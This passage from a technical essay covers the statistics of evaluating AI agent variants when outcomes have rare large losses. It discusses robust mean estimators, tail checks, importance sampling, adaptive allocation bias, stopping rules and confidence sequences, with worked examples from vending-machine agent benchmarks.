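Benchmarks that score agents in money are a better test of whether outcomes have extreme values, but they use very few runs. *AutoVend* had five models each manage a network of 20 simulated vending machines three times. The SD of final assets ranged from about 11% to 46% of the mean. All 15 runs ended with more than the starting capital. All three of the best model's runs beat a simple rule-based program, and none of the other 12 runs did, so a few very bad runs can't explain the weaker models' averages.

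This is evidence against a heavy tail of large losses, but only weak evidence about rare disasters. If each run had a 1% chance of a disaster, there would be an 86% chance of seeing none in 15 runs. All the runs also used the same simulated world and random seed, so they could not reveal disasters that only other market conditions would cause.

*AhaBench* (Cheng, Xu and colleagues, 2026) ran ten models five times each in a simulated vending business with refunds, phishing and machine faults. GLM 5.1 and Claude Opus 4.6 earned almost the same average profit, $2,884 and $2,834, but the 95% interval was $2,436 to $3,332 for GLM and $824 to $4,844 for Opus. These intervals imply SDs of about $360 and $1,620, so Neyman allocation would give Opus about 82% of any further runs split between the two.

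The intervals don't show whether all five Opus runs were widely scattered or one was far from the rest. If one run caused most of the spread, the estimated SD could be several times too high or too low, and the 82% would be unreliable. The team would have to look at the five individual results before acting on that figure.

In an easier version without such incidents, the model Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro had an average profit of $495 over five runs. Two runs went bankrupt, and three recovered after the agent learned which products fitted the machine. Each bankrupt run ended at a loss of $500, so the other three averaged about $1,160. A team that saw only those three would estimate a mean profit more than twice the five-run average and wouldn't know that failure was common.

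The bankruptcy rule also limits how much a run can lose. Several models finished close to −$500 in nearly every run, so their SDs were tiny. A deployed agent with access to a company's credit might lose much more, so SDs from such a simulator can understate the spread of outcomes in deployment. Neither benchmark shows a power-law tail in outcomes, and neither has enough runs to rule one out.

### Checks and their blind spot

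A good first check is the share of a variant's variance that comes from its most extreme run. The team divides that run's squared deviation from the average by the sum of all the squared deviations. With 200 outcomes from a bell-shaped distribution, the share is typically about 4%. With 200 runs of E that include two large losses, each loss accounts for about 46%. The team can then remove the most extreme run, recalculate the allocation and see how much the targets change. The run still belongs in the reported average, since removing it is only a test of the allocation.

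Plotting the estimated SD against the number of runs also helps. The estimate levels off for well-behaved outcomes, but rare extremes make it drift slowly downwards and then jump. If the variance is infinite, large jumps keep occurring and the estimate never levels off.

Estimated kurtosis is a poor warning sign of heavy tails in a small pilot. With 20 runs, the estimate can't exceed about 18, however extreme one run is, so it can never get near E's true value of 86. If the pilot contains no large loss, the estimate will be close to 3.

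To judge the shape of the tail, a team can plot the share of runs beyond each value, with logarithmic scales on both axes. A power law gives a straight line with a slope of −ν, while a light tail curves downwards. The *Hill estimator* gets ν from the *k* largest losses:

1/ν = average of ln(loss / next largest loss outside the *k*)

The estimate of the tail index has a relative error of about 1/√*k*, where *k* is the number of largest losses used. If the ten largest losses give an estimate of 3, the true index could easily be anywhere from 2 to 4. The team then could not tell whether its variance estimate was merely poor or the true variance was close to infinite.

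AI safety researchers use similar plots to forecast rare behaviour. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) extrapolates from the ten highest-risk queries in an evaluation set to the worst query among many more at deployment. It assumes that the logarithm of the share of queries above a risk score falls roughly linearly as the score rises. The forecasts were often accurate, but they depend on which ten queries happen to score highest, and an evaluation set may be too small to include the extreme behaviour.

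*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) tested a related forecast on 309 harmful queries with 25 paraphrases each. Estimates from 30% of these reliably predicted the chance of a very risky query among the other 70%. Both parts came from the same collection, so the test doesn't show whether the method would predict a kind of failure missing from the evaluation set.

Every check that uses only observed runs has this blind spot. Glynn and Juneja (2018), in *Selecting the best system and multi-armed bandits*, prove an extreme version of it. Suppose outcomes have no upper limit, the highest mean is best, and a procedure guarantees at most a 5% chance of choosing wrongly on every possible problem, even ones where the best variant leads by a known margin. Such a procedure needs an infinite number of runs on average, even if all the distributions are light-tailed.

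A tiny change in probabilities can change a mean by any amount. A 1 in 100,000 chance per run of losing $1 million lowers a variant's mean by $10, but 1,000 runs have only a 1% chance of including the loss. In the other 99% of 1,000-run experiments, no statistic calculated from the results could reveal it. Glynn and Juneja show that the problem becomes solvable if the experimenter has outside information that limits how extreme the outcomes can be.

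For an AI agent, that information can come from its permissions. Suppose the purchasing agent can lose at most $400 more than in an ordinary result, and 200 runs of E included no such loss. At 95% confidence, such losses could still occur in up to about 1.5% of runs. In the worst case, E's mean would be $6 lower than it appears, and its SD would be about $49 instead of $10. So we can't conclude from these 200 runs that E is better than C, or that it needs fewer runs.

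The team can do this calculation for each variant before reducing any variant's share. If the worst-case SD would change the allocation substantially, the team should keep that variant's share close to equal or lower the agent's spending limit. It can also search for the rare loss directly. According to *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026), researchers usually estimate rare risks either by extrapolation or by importance sampling, which tests more of the inputs likely to cause failures and then corrects the estimate for that oversampling.

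## Estimating differences when a few runs dominate the average

In 200 runs of E, each large loss lowers the average by almost $2, and the sample could easily contain zero to four of them. A team can use an average that limits the influence of single runs, report something other than the mean, estimate the large losses separately, or test more of the situations that cause them. Each remedy either needs information from outside the test results or changes what the test measures.

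### Averages that resist extreme runs

*Bandits with heavy tail* (Bubeck, Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi, 2012) compares three estimates of the mean that a few extreme runs can't move far. In the formulas below, *n* is the number of runs, *x*ₜ is the outcome of run *t*, and *L* = ln(1/δ), where δ is the accepted chance of error on each side. For a 95% interval, δ is 0.025 and *L* is 3.69.

The *truncated mean* replaces outcomes that are too far from zero with zero:

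truncated mean = (1/*n*) × sum of all *x*ₜ with |*x*ₜ| ≤ √(*u* × *t* / *L*)

The team must supply *u*, an upper limit on the average squared outcome. For E the true value is 63² + 40² = 5,569, so the cutoff rises from $39 for the first run to $549 for the 200th. A run of E with a large loss has an outcome of about −$322, which counts as zero in roughly the first 70 runs and in full after that. The result also depends on where zero lies on the outcome scale. The team can reduce this problem by subtracting a fixed reference value, such as $60, from every outcome before truncating and adding it back at the end.

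The *median of means* splits the runs into equal blocks, averages each block, and takes the median of those averages. Here is a small sample from E with one large loss:

| Block | Outcomes ($) | Block average ($) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 71, 58, 66 | 65 |
| 2 | 62, 75, 70 | 69 |
| 3 | 68, −322, 74 | −60 |
| 4 | 55, 72, 74 | 67 |
| 5 | 64, 80, 69 | 71 |

The plain average of the 15 runs is $42.40. The median of the block averages is $67, much closer to the true mean of $63. The method works because a large error in the median requires large errors in at least half the blocks, and the chance of that falls exponentially with the number of blocks. Bubeck and colleagues use about 8*L* + 1 blocks, or 30 for a 95% interval.

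*Catoni's estimator* reduces the weight of extreme runs gradually. It is the value θ that solves

sum of ψ(α(*x*ₜ − θ)) = 0

where ψ(*y*) can be ln(1 + *y* + *y*²/2) for positive *y* and −ln(1 − *y* + *y*²/2) for negative *y*. If ψ(*y*) were simply *y*, the solution would be the plain average. Because ψ grows only logarithmically, distant outcomes have less influence. The scale is α = √(2*L*(*n* − 2*L*)/*v*)/*n*, where *v* is an upper limit on the variance. With 200 runs of E and *v* = 1,600, a run $385 below the estimate counts as if it were about $317 below.

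The table shows the guaranteed error for 200 runs of E, assuming the team knows the correct limits. The guarantee for the plain average comes from Chebyshev's inequality, which holds for any distribution with a finite variance.

| Estimate | Limit the team must supply | Guaranteed error | 95% interval ($) | 99.9% interval ($) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | Variance *v* | √(*v*/(2δ*n*)) | ± 12.6 | ± 89.4 |
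| Truncated mean | Average squared outcome *u* | 4√(*uL*/*n*) | ± 40.5 | ± 58.2 |
| Median of means | Variance *v* | √(192*v*(*L* + 1/8)/*n*) | ± 76.5 | ± 108.9 |
| Catoni's estimator | Variance *v* | 2√(*vL*/*n*) | ± 10.9 | ± 15.6 |

The usual formula gives ± $5.5 at 95%, but without any guarantee at this sample size. As the allowed chance of error δ shrinks, the guaranteed margins of the three robust estimates grow only with the square root of ln(1/δ), whereas the plain average's grows with √(1/δ). The robust estimates therefore help most when the team needs a very small δ, for example because it wants many intervals to be right at once. At 95%, only Catoni's estimator has a smaller guaranteed margin than the plain average, and only slightly. The median of means' guaranteed margin of ± $76.5 uses constants from a cautious proof, and the estimator's typical error is much smaller.

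### How the median of means can miss the loss

The median of means resists extreme runs, which is a disadvantage when those runs are a real part of the mean. With 200 runs of E in 30 blocks of six, each block has a 6% chance of containing a large loss, so usually only one or two blocks do, and the median does not depend on how large those losses are. It is typically near $66.60, which is $3.60 above E's true mean and also above C's true mean of $66. A team that compared medians of means would rank E above C nearly 60% of the time, compared with about 20% for plain averages.

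Adding runs corrects this slowly. Even if E got the whole budget of 1,000 runs, 72% of the blocks would contain no large loss and the estimate would still be about $66. For half the blocks to contain a large loss, each would need about 69 runs, or 2,070 runs across 30 blocks. Using fewer blocks helps, but with five blocks of 40 runs, the median still comes from a block without a large loss 79% of the time.

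Catoni's estimator does better here, with a typical overestimate of about $0.70 from 200 runs. But it can't correct for a loss that never appeared in the runs, and its interval is valid only if the variance is within the assumed bound. If the team took *v* = 100 from a pilot without large losses, the formula would give ± $2.70, which is far too narrow. The bound has to come from other information, such as the agent's spending limit or records of earlier failures.

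Lee, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Optimal Algorithms for Stochastic Multi-Armed Bandits with Heavy Tailed Rewards*, offer an estimator that needs no such limit to compute. When the variance is finite, its error is at most

(*c* × *L* + average squared outcome / (2*c*)) / √*n*

where *c* is a scale the team chooses. The true average squared outcome still appears in the formula, so the team can calculate the estimate without knowing it but can't state an interval.

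To estimate a difference between variants, the team should apply a robust method to the differences themselves. On shared tasks, these are the task-by-task differences. With separate tasks and equal numbers of runs, the team can match the first run of A with the first run of E, the second with the second, and so on. The variance of these differences is 400 + 1,600 = 2,000, and Catoni's interval for 200 of them is ± $12.1, compared with ± $17.8 from calculating an interval for each variant and adding the widths. The proofs require independent observations, so a team that repeats tasks should first average each task's repeats. They also require the number of runs to be fixed in advance, but Catoni-style confidence sequences remove this restriction.

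### Why the data alone are not enough

Bahadur and Savage proved in *The Nonexistence of Certain Statistical Procedures in Nonparametric Problems* (1956) that no method can avoid outside assumptions. If a method for estimating the mean always gives a finite interval for even one distribution with a finite mean and variance, then there are other such distributions for which its interval almost never contains the true mean.

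As in the selection result described earlier, a loss too rare to appear in the sample can still move the true mean by any amount. The *bootstrap* can't account for such a loss, because it estimates uncertainty by repeatedly drawing new samples from the observed runs.

*Finite Sample Nonparametric Inference and Large Sample Efficiency* (Romano and Wolf, 2000) explains that an interval can be valid for every sample size if the range of outcomes is known. An older method by Anderson gives a 95% interval that extends at most about 1.36 × range / √*n* either way. If E's outcomes must lie between −$350 and $150, that is at most about $48 either way for 200 runs. Romano and Wolf construct an interval that is also valid for every sample size and becomes as narrow as the usual one when the number of runs is very large. The usual interval and the bootstrap aren't valid for every sample size even when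 the range is known, because a small sample can miss the rare outcome.

For selection, Glynn and Juneja truncate or cap outcomes using a known limit on their size, such as a limit on their average square. The required number of runs then grows only in proportion to ln(1/δ), where δ is the accepted chance of a wrong choice. In *Optimal δ-Correct Best-Arm Selection for Heavy-Tailed Distributions* (2020), Agrawal, Juneja and Glynn develop an algorithm for this setting and find batch sizes that speed it up. Shin and colleagues note that the impossibility result for selection is less of a problem with a fixed budget, since the team doesn't have to decide when it has enough evidence. The team still has to choose a variant at the end, but it can't guarantee a limit on the chance of being wrong.

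### Reporting something other than the mean

A team can also choose a quantity that rare extremes barely affect, such as the mean when every outcome below −$50 is counted as −$50. With this cap, E's mean is about $65.70 and its SD falls from $40 to about $15, so E needs far fewer runs. But C's lead over E shrinks from $3 to about $0.30, because the cap removes an average of $2.70 in real losses per run.

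Capping is correct if the cap exists in deployment, for example because an insurer pays everything beyond it. Otherwise the team should also report the *expected excess loss*, which is the average amount by which losses exceed the cap, counting runs within the cap as zero. For E this is $2.72, and subtracting it from the capped mean gives the true mean of $63.

The median measures what a typical purchase is worth, not the average across all purchases. E's median is about $66.80, slightly above C's $66, and would stay the same if each large loss were a thousand times worse. Ignoring the size of extreme values may be acceptable for a measure such as completion time, when users care about the usual wait, but it is wrong for a company that bears the total cost. Over 100,000 purchases, E would earn $300,000 less than C despite its higher median.

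The probability of a large loss suits a safety requirement, such as at most one unauthorised order above $300 in 1,000 purchases. Each run either passes or fails, so no single run can dominate the result. But comparing rare failures still takes many runs. The team needs about 4,700 runs of each variant for an 80% chance of detecting the difference between failure rates of 1% and 0.5%. This measure also treats losses of $301 and $30,000 as equally bad, so it works best when any loss above the threshold is unacceptable.

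### Estimating how often and how much

If the mean matters, the team can estimate its ordinary and extreme parts separately:

mean = average without the extra loss − rate of large losses × average extra loss

For E this is 66.90 − 0.01 × 389 = $63. The ordinary part is easy to estimate. With 200 runs of each variant, E's ordinary advantage over A is $6.90 ± $3.10. Nearly all the remaining uncertainty comes from the rate of large losses.

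Suppose *n* runs include no large loss. If the true rate of large losses is *p*, the chance of this is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% gives the highest plausible rate at 95% confidence, which is roughly 3/*n* because ln(0.05) is about −3. The table uses the exact formula and assumes that a large loss costs at most $400 more than an ordinary result.

| Runs without a large loss | Highest plausible rate | Possible reduction in the mean ($) |
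|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% | 56 |
| 50 | 5.8% | 23 |
| 200 | 1.5% | 6 |
| 299 | 1.0% | 4 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 1.20 |

The same calculation gives the number of runs needed to see a rare event. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one event that occurs in 1% of runs, *n* must be at least ln(0.05)/ln(0.99), which rounds up to 299. Five variants would need 1,495 runs, about 1.5 times the whole budget. If all five had such losses, the chance of seeing at least one in every variant would still be only 77%. Raising that chance to 95% would take 2,285 runs in total.

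Measuring the rate of large losses also takes many more runs than seeing one. Two losses in 200 runs are consistent with a rate from 0.12% to 3.6%. If each loss costs an extra $389, large losses add between about $0.50 and $14 to E's average cost per run. The relative error of an estimated rate is about 1 divided by the square root of the number of losses, so an error of 10% requires around 100 losses, or 10,000 runs of E at the observed rate of 1%.

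Comparing rates between variants is just as hard. If E has two losses in 200 runs and A has none in 200, that is only weak evidence that E is riskier, because if the two were equally risky, both losses would fall on E a quarter of the time.

The size of a loss may be easier to learn. If a mistaken order costs about the same whichever variant places it, the team can pool the sizes from all variants, or use invoices from past incidents, and estimate only the rate of mistaken orders separately for each variant. Assuming similar costs would be a mistake for E if its new software allows bigger orders.

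### Testing more of the dangerous situations

When the team knows where failures tend to happen, it can use the importance sampling mentioned earlier. The team then weights each run by its situation's share of real tasks divided by that situation's share of test runs.

Suppose E's large losses occur only when a supplier's listing doesn't make clear whether a price is for one item or a case. Such listings make up 5% of tasks, and the agent makes the mistake on 20% of them, which gives the overall rate of 1%. If the team uses 100 of E's 200 runs on these tasks, it can expect 20 large losses instead of two. Each of these runs has a weight of 0.05/0.5 = 0.1, and each of the others has a weight of 0.95/0.5 = 1.9.

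The squared standard error of E's weighted average is then

0.05² × 24,300/100 + 0.95² × 100/100 = 1.51

where 24,300 is the variance among runs with unclear listings and 100 the variance among the rest. The standard error falls from $2.83 to $1.23. Reaching that precision with ordinary sampling would take about 1,060 runs of E alone. No other remedy in this section gains as much without changing the quantity being estimated.

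The gain depends on knowing which tasks are dangerous and how common they are. If unclear listings made up 10% of tasks, the team would underestimate the losses from these mistakes by half. If another kind of task also caused large losses, the team would have fewer runs in which to discover it. Ahn and Kim (2023) decided against importance sampling in *Risk-Sensitive Ordinal Optimization* for a related reason: it typically needs tuning that depends heavily on the problem. A sensible precaution is to keep a good share of runs on ordinary tasks and use the same mix for every variant, because a change may move failures from one kind of task to another.

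### Allocation methods for choosing the safest variant

Ahn and Kim's 2023 method divides runs to find the system with the lowest probability of a loss above some threshold. Counting such losses works badly when the threshold is high. Ahn and Kim prove that, in most cases, the best error exponent possible with counting shrinks towards zero as the threshold rises, because hardly any runs exceed it.

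They solve this by assuming that the losses follow a known type of distribution, such as a normal or Pareto distribution, with unknown parameters. Every run then helps to estimate the parameter that controls the tail, and they allocate runs so that errors in ranking these parameters disappear as fast as possible. In simulations of ten systems with budgets of 5,000 to 20,000 runs, this method chose wrongly less often than equal allocation for all six types of distribution tested. But the assumption is risky, because a normal curve fitted to E's ordinary runs would imply that a loss of $322 is practically impossible.

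Ahn and Kim (2025), in *Data-Driven Sequential Sampling for Tail Risk Mitigation*, assume that losses have power-law tails but not that their exact distribution is known. They prove that for sufficiently extreme losses, the system with the lightest tail is safest by several common measures, including the probability of a large loss and the expected excess loss. Their method estimates each system's tail index from its largest losses and updates the allocation after each batch to identify the lightest tail as fast as possible.

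An improved version also handles systems with equal tail indices, by extrapolating from moderate losses:

chance of a loss above *x* ≈ 0.1 × (*q*/*x*)^ν

Here *q* is the loss that 10% of runs exceed and ν is the tail index. If 10% of runs lose more than $100 and ν is 2, about 0.1% should lose more than $1,000. In simulations of ten systems, the improved version made fewer wrong choices than existing methods, whether or not two systems had the same tail index.

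The method suits a team that has already found several variants with acceptable means and wants the one least likely to cause a disaster. It doesn't estimate how much the variants differ, and it doesn't work for light tails. The simulations started with 100 runs per system, which would use half the purchasing team's budget. E's losses jump from ordinary results to about −$322 with nothing between, so they don't follow a power law, and extrapolating from its moderate losses would give a meaningless answer.

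### Dividing the runs

To protect its allocation, the team can give each variant a minimum share of the runs, use a cautious limit on each variance, or divide the runs equally. The best choice depends on how rare the extreme runs are and whether their size has a known limit.

A minimum share works if it is large enough to reveal the failures that matter. For failures in 5% of runs, 59 runs per variant give a 95% chance of seeing at least one. The team can then allocate the remaining runs according to the estimated SDs and keep updating those estimates. For failures in 1% of runs, the same chance requires 299 runs per variant, which is more than this budget allows.

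When losses are rarer but have a known maximum, the team can replace each estimated variance with the largest plausible one:

cautious variance = estimated variance + *p*(1 − *p*) × (largest extra loss)²

where *p* is the highest plausible rate, about 3/*n* if no large loss has appeared. Suppose each variant has had 100 runs without a large loss, and the largest extra loss is $400. The cautious SDs are about $71 for A and B, $74 for C, and $68 for D and E. They are almost equal because the losses that the team may have missed matter much more than the scatter it has seen. E's consistent early results therefore no longer cost it runs.

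Outside information can justify a more unequal split. If D's safeguard reliably limits the extra loss to $50, D's cautious SD is only $13. To minimise the total variance of the differences from A, the team can stop D at 100 runs and give 359 to A, 179 to B, 188 to C and 174 to E. With the true SDs, this plan has a total variance of 21.7, compared with 23.0 for equal allocation and 19.6 for the best plan. The team should first test the safeguard, perhaps by sending it forbidden orders without running the agent.

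Robust intervals lead to a similar result under the interval-width rule. The width of Catoni's interval depends on the assumed variance and the number of runs, but not on the outcomes. If the team assumes the same variance limit for every variant, the variant with the fewest runs always has the widest interval, so the rule allocates runs equally.

Equal allocation is the best default when the team has no reliable limit on losses or when the tails follow a power law. Broadie and colleagues proved that, with power-law tails, the choice between fixed splits doesn't affect the long-run rate of selection errors. For estimating differences, equal allocation adds little variance even if the tails turn out to be light. In the purchasing example, its total variance is 17% above the minimum. If a pilot misses E's losses but gets the other SDs right, the allocation meant to minimise that variance gives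 E only about 91 runs, and total variance is 46% above the minimum. If the variance may be infinite, Neyman allocation has no true SD to use, so the team should divide the runs equally and report a capped mean and the rate of losses beyond the cap.

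## Stopping and reporting valid intervals

The formula for a 95% confidence interval treats the number of runs as fixed before the test. In an adaptive experiment, that number depends on earlier outcomes, and the team may also decide when to stop or which variant to report after looking at the results. These decisions can bias the averages and make intervals miss the true mean more than 5% of the time. Both errors are usually much smaller if the decisions depend only on how much the outcomes vary, not on which variant is ahead.

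### How adaptive decisions bias an average

Nie, Tian and colleagues (2018) prove in *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias* that rules which give more runs to variants with high averages tend to make every variant's average too low. A variant that starts with lucky results gets more runs, which pull its average back towards the true mean, while one that starts with unlucky results gets fewer, so its average stays low. With more than two variants, the proof also requires that when a variant isn't chosen for a run, its results don't affect which other variant is chosen.

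Their smallest example can be worked by hand. Variants X and Y both have a true pass rate of 50%. Each gets one run, and a third run goes to the one with the better result, or to X if they tie. The four cases below are equally likely.

| First run of X | First run of Y | Third run goes to | Expected average of X | Expected average of Y | Expected average of the final leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
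| Pass | Pass | X | 75% | 100% | 100% |
| Pass | Fail | X | 75% | 0% | 75% |
| Fail | Pass | Y | 0% | 75% | 75% |
| Fail | Fail | X | 25% | 0% | 25% |
| Mean of the four rows | | | 43.75% | 43.75% | 68.75% |

In expectation, each variant's average is 6.25 percentage points too low, but a team that reports only the leader's average will report a figure 18.75 points too high.

Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2019) show in *Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?* that this reversal is general. Favouring promising variants biases averages downwards, while stopping on a good result or choosing a variant for its good results biases them upwards. If the team alternates between X and Y and stops when X first passes, X's expected average is 69%.

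When a procedure does all three, the direction of the net bias isn't obvious. For lil' UCB, a popular algorithm for finding the best variant, it is provably always upward. A developer who ships the variant it picks should therefore expect somewhat worse results than the test showed, which is another reason to measure that variant again with fresh runs.

### Why allocation by spread does less harm

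Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo also give an exact formula for the bias of a variant's average:

bias = −(covariance of the average and the number of runs) / (expected number of runs)

The interval-width rule and Neyman allocation set the number of runs from estimated SDs, not from averages. If outcomes are symmetric around their mean, as in a bell curve, the averages stay unbiased. Mirroring every outcome around its variant's true mean, so that a run $10 above the mean becomes one $10 below it, leaves the estimated SDs and the allocation unchanged but reverses the sign of the error in each average. The mirrored experiment is just as likely as the original, so the errors cancel on average.

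Skewed outcomes break this symmetry. For the version of E with rare large losses, a pilot that contains no large loss leads to so few new runs that the final average is still about $1.47 too high, while a pilot with one large loss leads to so many that the final average is only about $0.40 too low. Weighting these errors by their probabilities gives the upward bias of about $1 mentioned earlier.

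The same thing happens in pass/fail tests. If a variant's true pass rate is above 50%, an unluckily low observed rate raises the estimated SD, so the variant gets more runs, while a luckily high rate leads to fewer. This biases the average upwards, or downwards if the true rate is below 50%.

### Stopping when the interval is narrow enough

A team without a fixed budget might keep running a variant until the interval around its average is narrow enough, say ± $2. It recomputes the SD after every run and stops as soon as

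1.96 × estimated SD / √*n* ≤ 2

Wu and Kawai (2025) review such rules in *Stopping rules for Monte Carlo methods*. Chow and Robbins proved the central result in 1965. For independent outcomes with a finite variance, the chance that the final interval contains the true mean approaches 95% as the target width shrinks to zero. The number of runs also approaches the number a team would have chosen if it had known the SD, which is about 384 for A.

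Within a fixed budget, the interval-width rule works similarly to fixed-width stopping, because a variant stops getting runs when its interval becomes narrower than the others. The weaknesses of fixed-width stopping therefore affect the purchasing team too.

Glynn and Whitt (1992), in *The Asymptotic Validity of Sequential Stopping Rules for Stochastic Simulations*, extend the result to many other estimates under two conditions. The whole path of the running estimate, suitably scaled, must approach a known random process, and the estimated variance must converge to the true one with probability 1. But these results only cover very small target widths. Flegal and Gong (2013), in *Relative fixed-width stopping rules for Markov chain Monte Carlo simulations*, point out that the plain rule can stop far too early if the first variance estimates are poor.

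In the unlucky start described earlier, E's first two runs end at $61 and $63, which gives an interval of ± $1.96. The rule stops after these two runs, although E needs about 1,540. Flegal and Gong prevent this by requiring a minimum number of runs and adding a small amount, such as 1/*n*, to the width before comparing it with the target.

A milder problem is that the final SD tends to be slightly too low, because the rule stops too early when it underestimates the variance but never stops early because of an overestimate. Nordin and Schultzberg (2024), in *Precision-based designs for sequential randomized experiments*, correct for this by using an upper bound on the variance that holds at every stage. They simulated comparisons of two variants with eight combinations of outcome distributions. The plain rule's 90% intervals generally contained the true difference slightly less than 90% of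 the time, and the intervals based on the upper bound generally did so slightly more than 90% of the time. Both rates approached 90% as the target width shrank.

They also prove that the estimated difference has no bias if the experiment splits its runs equally and the two variants differ only by a constant amount, because the biases of the two averages cancel. When skewed outcomes had different shapes in the two variants, some bias remained, but it disappeared as the target shrank.

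Very skewed outcomes are harder to handle. Wu and Kawai ran 10,000 simulated experiments for each case below, stopping each experiment when the 95% interval reached ±10% of the true mean.

| Outcomes | Minimum runs | Average runs at stopping | Intervals containing the true mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential, moderately skewed | 30 | 431 | 95.7% |
| Lognormal, more skewed | 100 | 667 | 93.5% |
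| Lognormal, extremely skewed | 100 | 12,079 | 84.4% |
| Lognormal, extremely skewed | 1,000 | 12,104 | 84.6% |

Raising the minimum to 1,000 runs hardly helped in the extreme case, because even 12,000 runs often missed the outcomes that account for much of the variance. A more cautious rule almost always produced an interval containing the mean, but it needed about 169,000 runs.

If the variance is infinite, the rule can fail even with an unlimited number of runs. The same extreme outcomes then determine both the error of the average and when the runs stop, so the usual multiplier of 1.96 is wrong. *Extending Subsampling to Sequential Stopping* (Blanchet, Glynn and Yang, 2026) replaces it with an estimate from the data. The method repeats shorter versions of the stopping experiment while the main one is running and sets the interval from the distribution of their errors. The guarantee again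 holds only as the target width shrinks.

Stopping on width also lets a team forecast its costs. For two variants with equal numbers of runs and a target of ± *d* for the difference, the forecast is

total runs = 2 × (1.96/*d*)² × (sum of the two estimated variances)

For A and C, a target of ± $3 requires about 1,110 runs, so a team with a budget of 1,000 can learn after the pilot that it must accept a wider interval. The team can also abandon the test at this point without biasing the result much, if it bases the decision on the SDs and not on the estimated difference.

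Stopping because the difference looks significant is much more harmful. Suppose C is no better than A, and the team checks the ordinary 95% interval after each of five equal batches and stops if the interval excludes zero. The team will wrongly find a difference about 14% of the time.

### Fixing the allocation after the pilot

The simplest remedy is to decide once, after the pilot, how many more runs each variant gets, and to estimate the means from those later runs only. The run counts then don't depend on any outcome used in the estimates, so the ordinary interval is as reliable as in a test planned in advance.

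With 100 pilot runs out of 1,000 and the purchasing team's estimated SDs from the earlier example, discarding the pilot data would give a total variance of about 22.2 for the four differences from A. Keeping the data gives 19.96, and equal allocation, which needs no pilot, gives 23.0. Discarding the pilot data therefore loses most of the gain from adaptive allocation. The team should keep the data if the outcomes look symmetric.

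Discarding the pilot removes the upward bias in E's average. But if no rare loss occurred in the pilot, E still gets too few runs and needs the larger minimum share or outside limit described earlier.

### Weighting by known probabilities

If the team picks the variant for each run at random and records the probabilities, it can correct the estimates afterwards. *Confidence Intervals for Policy Evaluation in Adaptive Experiments* (Hadad, Hirshberg and colleagues, 2019) explains the method with two identical variants. The experiment splits the first half of the runs equally, then gives each later run to the current leader with 90% probability. With 1,000 runs and a standard deviation of $20, both plain averages end up about $0.17 too low.

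Dividing each outcome by the probability of choosing its variant removes this bias, but the resulting estimates don't follow a bell curve across repeated experiments. Even with the augmented estimator used in adaptive Neyman allocation, a variant's standard error is about $0.79 if it was ahead at the halfway point and $1.55 if it was behind, so its estimates are a mixture of a narrow distribution and a wide one.

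Hadad and colleagues therefore add a second set of weights, *h*, chosen to even out how much each run contributes to the variance:

estimate = sum of (*h* × corrected outcome) / sum of *h*

A run's contribution is proportional to *h*² divided by the probability of choosing the variant. Setting *h* to the square root of that probability therefore makes all contributions equal. In the example, the standard errors become about $0.76 and $1.24, close to the plain average's $0.76 and $1.15. With suitable weights, the error divided by its estimated standard error follows a bell curve in large experiments, so the usual 1.96 applies again.

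This method can't repair an experiment that has already followed the interval-width rule. The rule always picks the variant with the widest interval, so every other variant has zero probability of being picked, and no weighting can correct for that. The team has to randomize from the start, for example by following the rule for 80% of runs and choosing a variant at random for the rest.

It may not need to, though. Hadad and colleagues note that plain averages are adequate in long experiments if the probabilities of assigning a run to each variant quickly settle at fixed values. They usually do under allocation by SD when outcomes are well behaved. They may not settle under a rule that favours the apparent leader when two variants are nearly equal, because chance decides which one the rule favours.

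### Confidence sequences

With a confidence sequence, the team can check the results after every run, stop for any reason and still trust the latest interval. A 95% confidence sequence gives an interval at each sample size, with a 95% chance that all of them contain the true mean. An ordinary 95% interval is designed to have that chance at a single sample size chosen in advance.

Wang and Ramdas (2023), in *Catoni-style confidence sequences for heavy-tailed mean estimation*, quote a standard formula for bell-shaped outcomes with a known SD:

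interval = average ± SD × √((*n* + 1) × ln(4(*n* + 1)/α²)) / *n*

where α is the accepted chance of error, here 0.05. After 200 runs the interval extends 0.252 SDs either way, compared with 0.139 for the ordinary interval, so it is 1.8 times as wide. For the bell-shaped version of E that means ± $10.1 instead of ± $5.5. Matching the ordinary interval's width would take about 730 runs.

This approach takes many runs if the team only wants an interval of a set width. Nordin and Schultzberg tested a related confidence sequence as a rule for stopping at a set width. It contained the true difference almost every time but used far more runs than necessary, especially with skewed outcomes. The approach makes more sense when a change might turn out much better than expected. If C's true advantage over A were $12 instead of $6, a team testing both on shared tasks, with a correlation of 0.5, could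 typically stop after about 57 tasks and report a real improvement.

The formula isn't valid for rare, large losses. For these, Wang and Ramdas extend Catoni's estimator to a sequence that needs only an upper limit *v* on the variance. The interval contains every value *m* for which

|sum of ψ(λₜ(*x*ₜ − *m*))| ≤ *v* × (sum of λₜ²)/2 + ln(2/α)

Here ψ is the same slowly growing function as before, *x*ₜ is the outcome of run *t*, and the scale λₜ shrinks roughly like 1/√*t*. With their recommended scale and *v* = 1,600, the interval for 200 runs of E extends roughly $9 either way. (The ± $10.9 given earlier for Catoni's estimator is a worst-case guarantee, and an interval calculated from the data is usually narrower.)

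Simulations with heavy-tailed outcomes compared Catoni's ordinary interval with the confidence sequence after every observation up to 800. The ordinary interval had soon missed the mean at least once in more than 5% of experiments, while the confidence sequence stayed below 5% throughout.

As with Catoni's estimator, the limit *v* has to come from outside the test. *Catoni-style Confidence Sequences under Infinite Variance* (Bhatt, Fang and colleagues, 2022) offers a version for cases where the variance may be infinite. It needs a limit on a lower power of the deviations, such as their average 1.5th power. Its intervals shrink more slowly, and with the 1.5th power, halving their width takes at least eight times as many runs.

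To compare two variants on shared tasks, the team can apply a confidence sequence to the task-by-task differences. If the variants run on separate tasks, the team can calculate a 97.5% sequence for each and add the two half-widths to get the half-width for the difference. Both methods assume that the true means stay the same, so their coverage guarantees may not hold if a hosted model changes during the test.

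### Several comparisons with one baseline

The purchasing team reports four differences from A, each with a 95% interval that could miss the true difference. If all variants had the same SD and number of runs, the chance that all four intervals were right would be about 84%. It would be 81% if the shared baseline didn't make the errors correlated.

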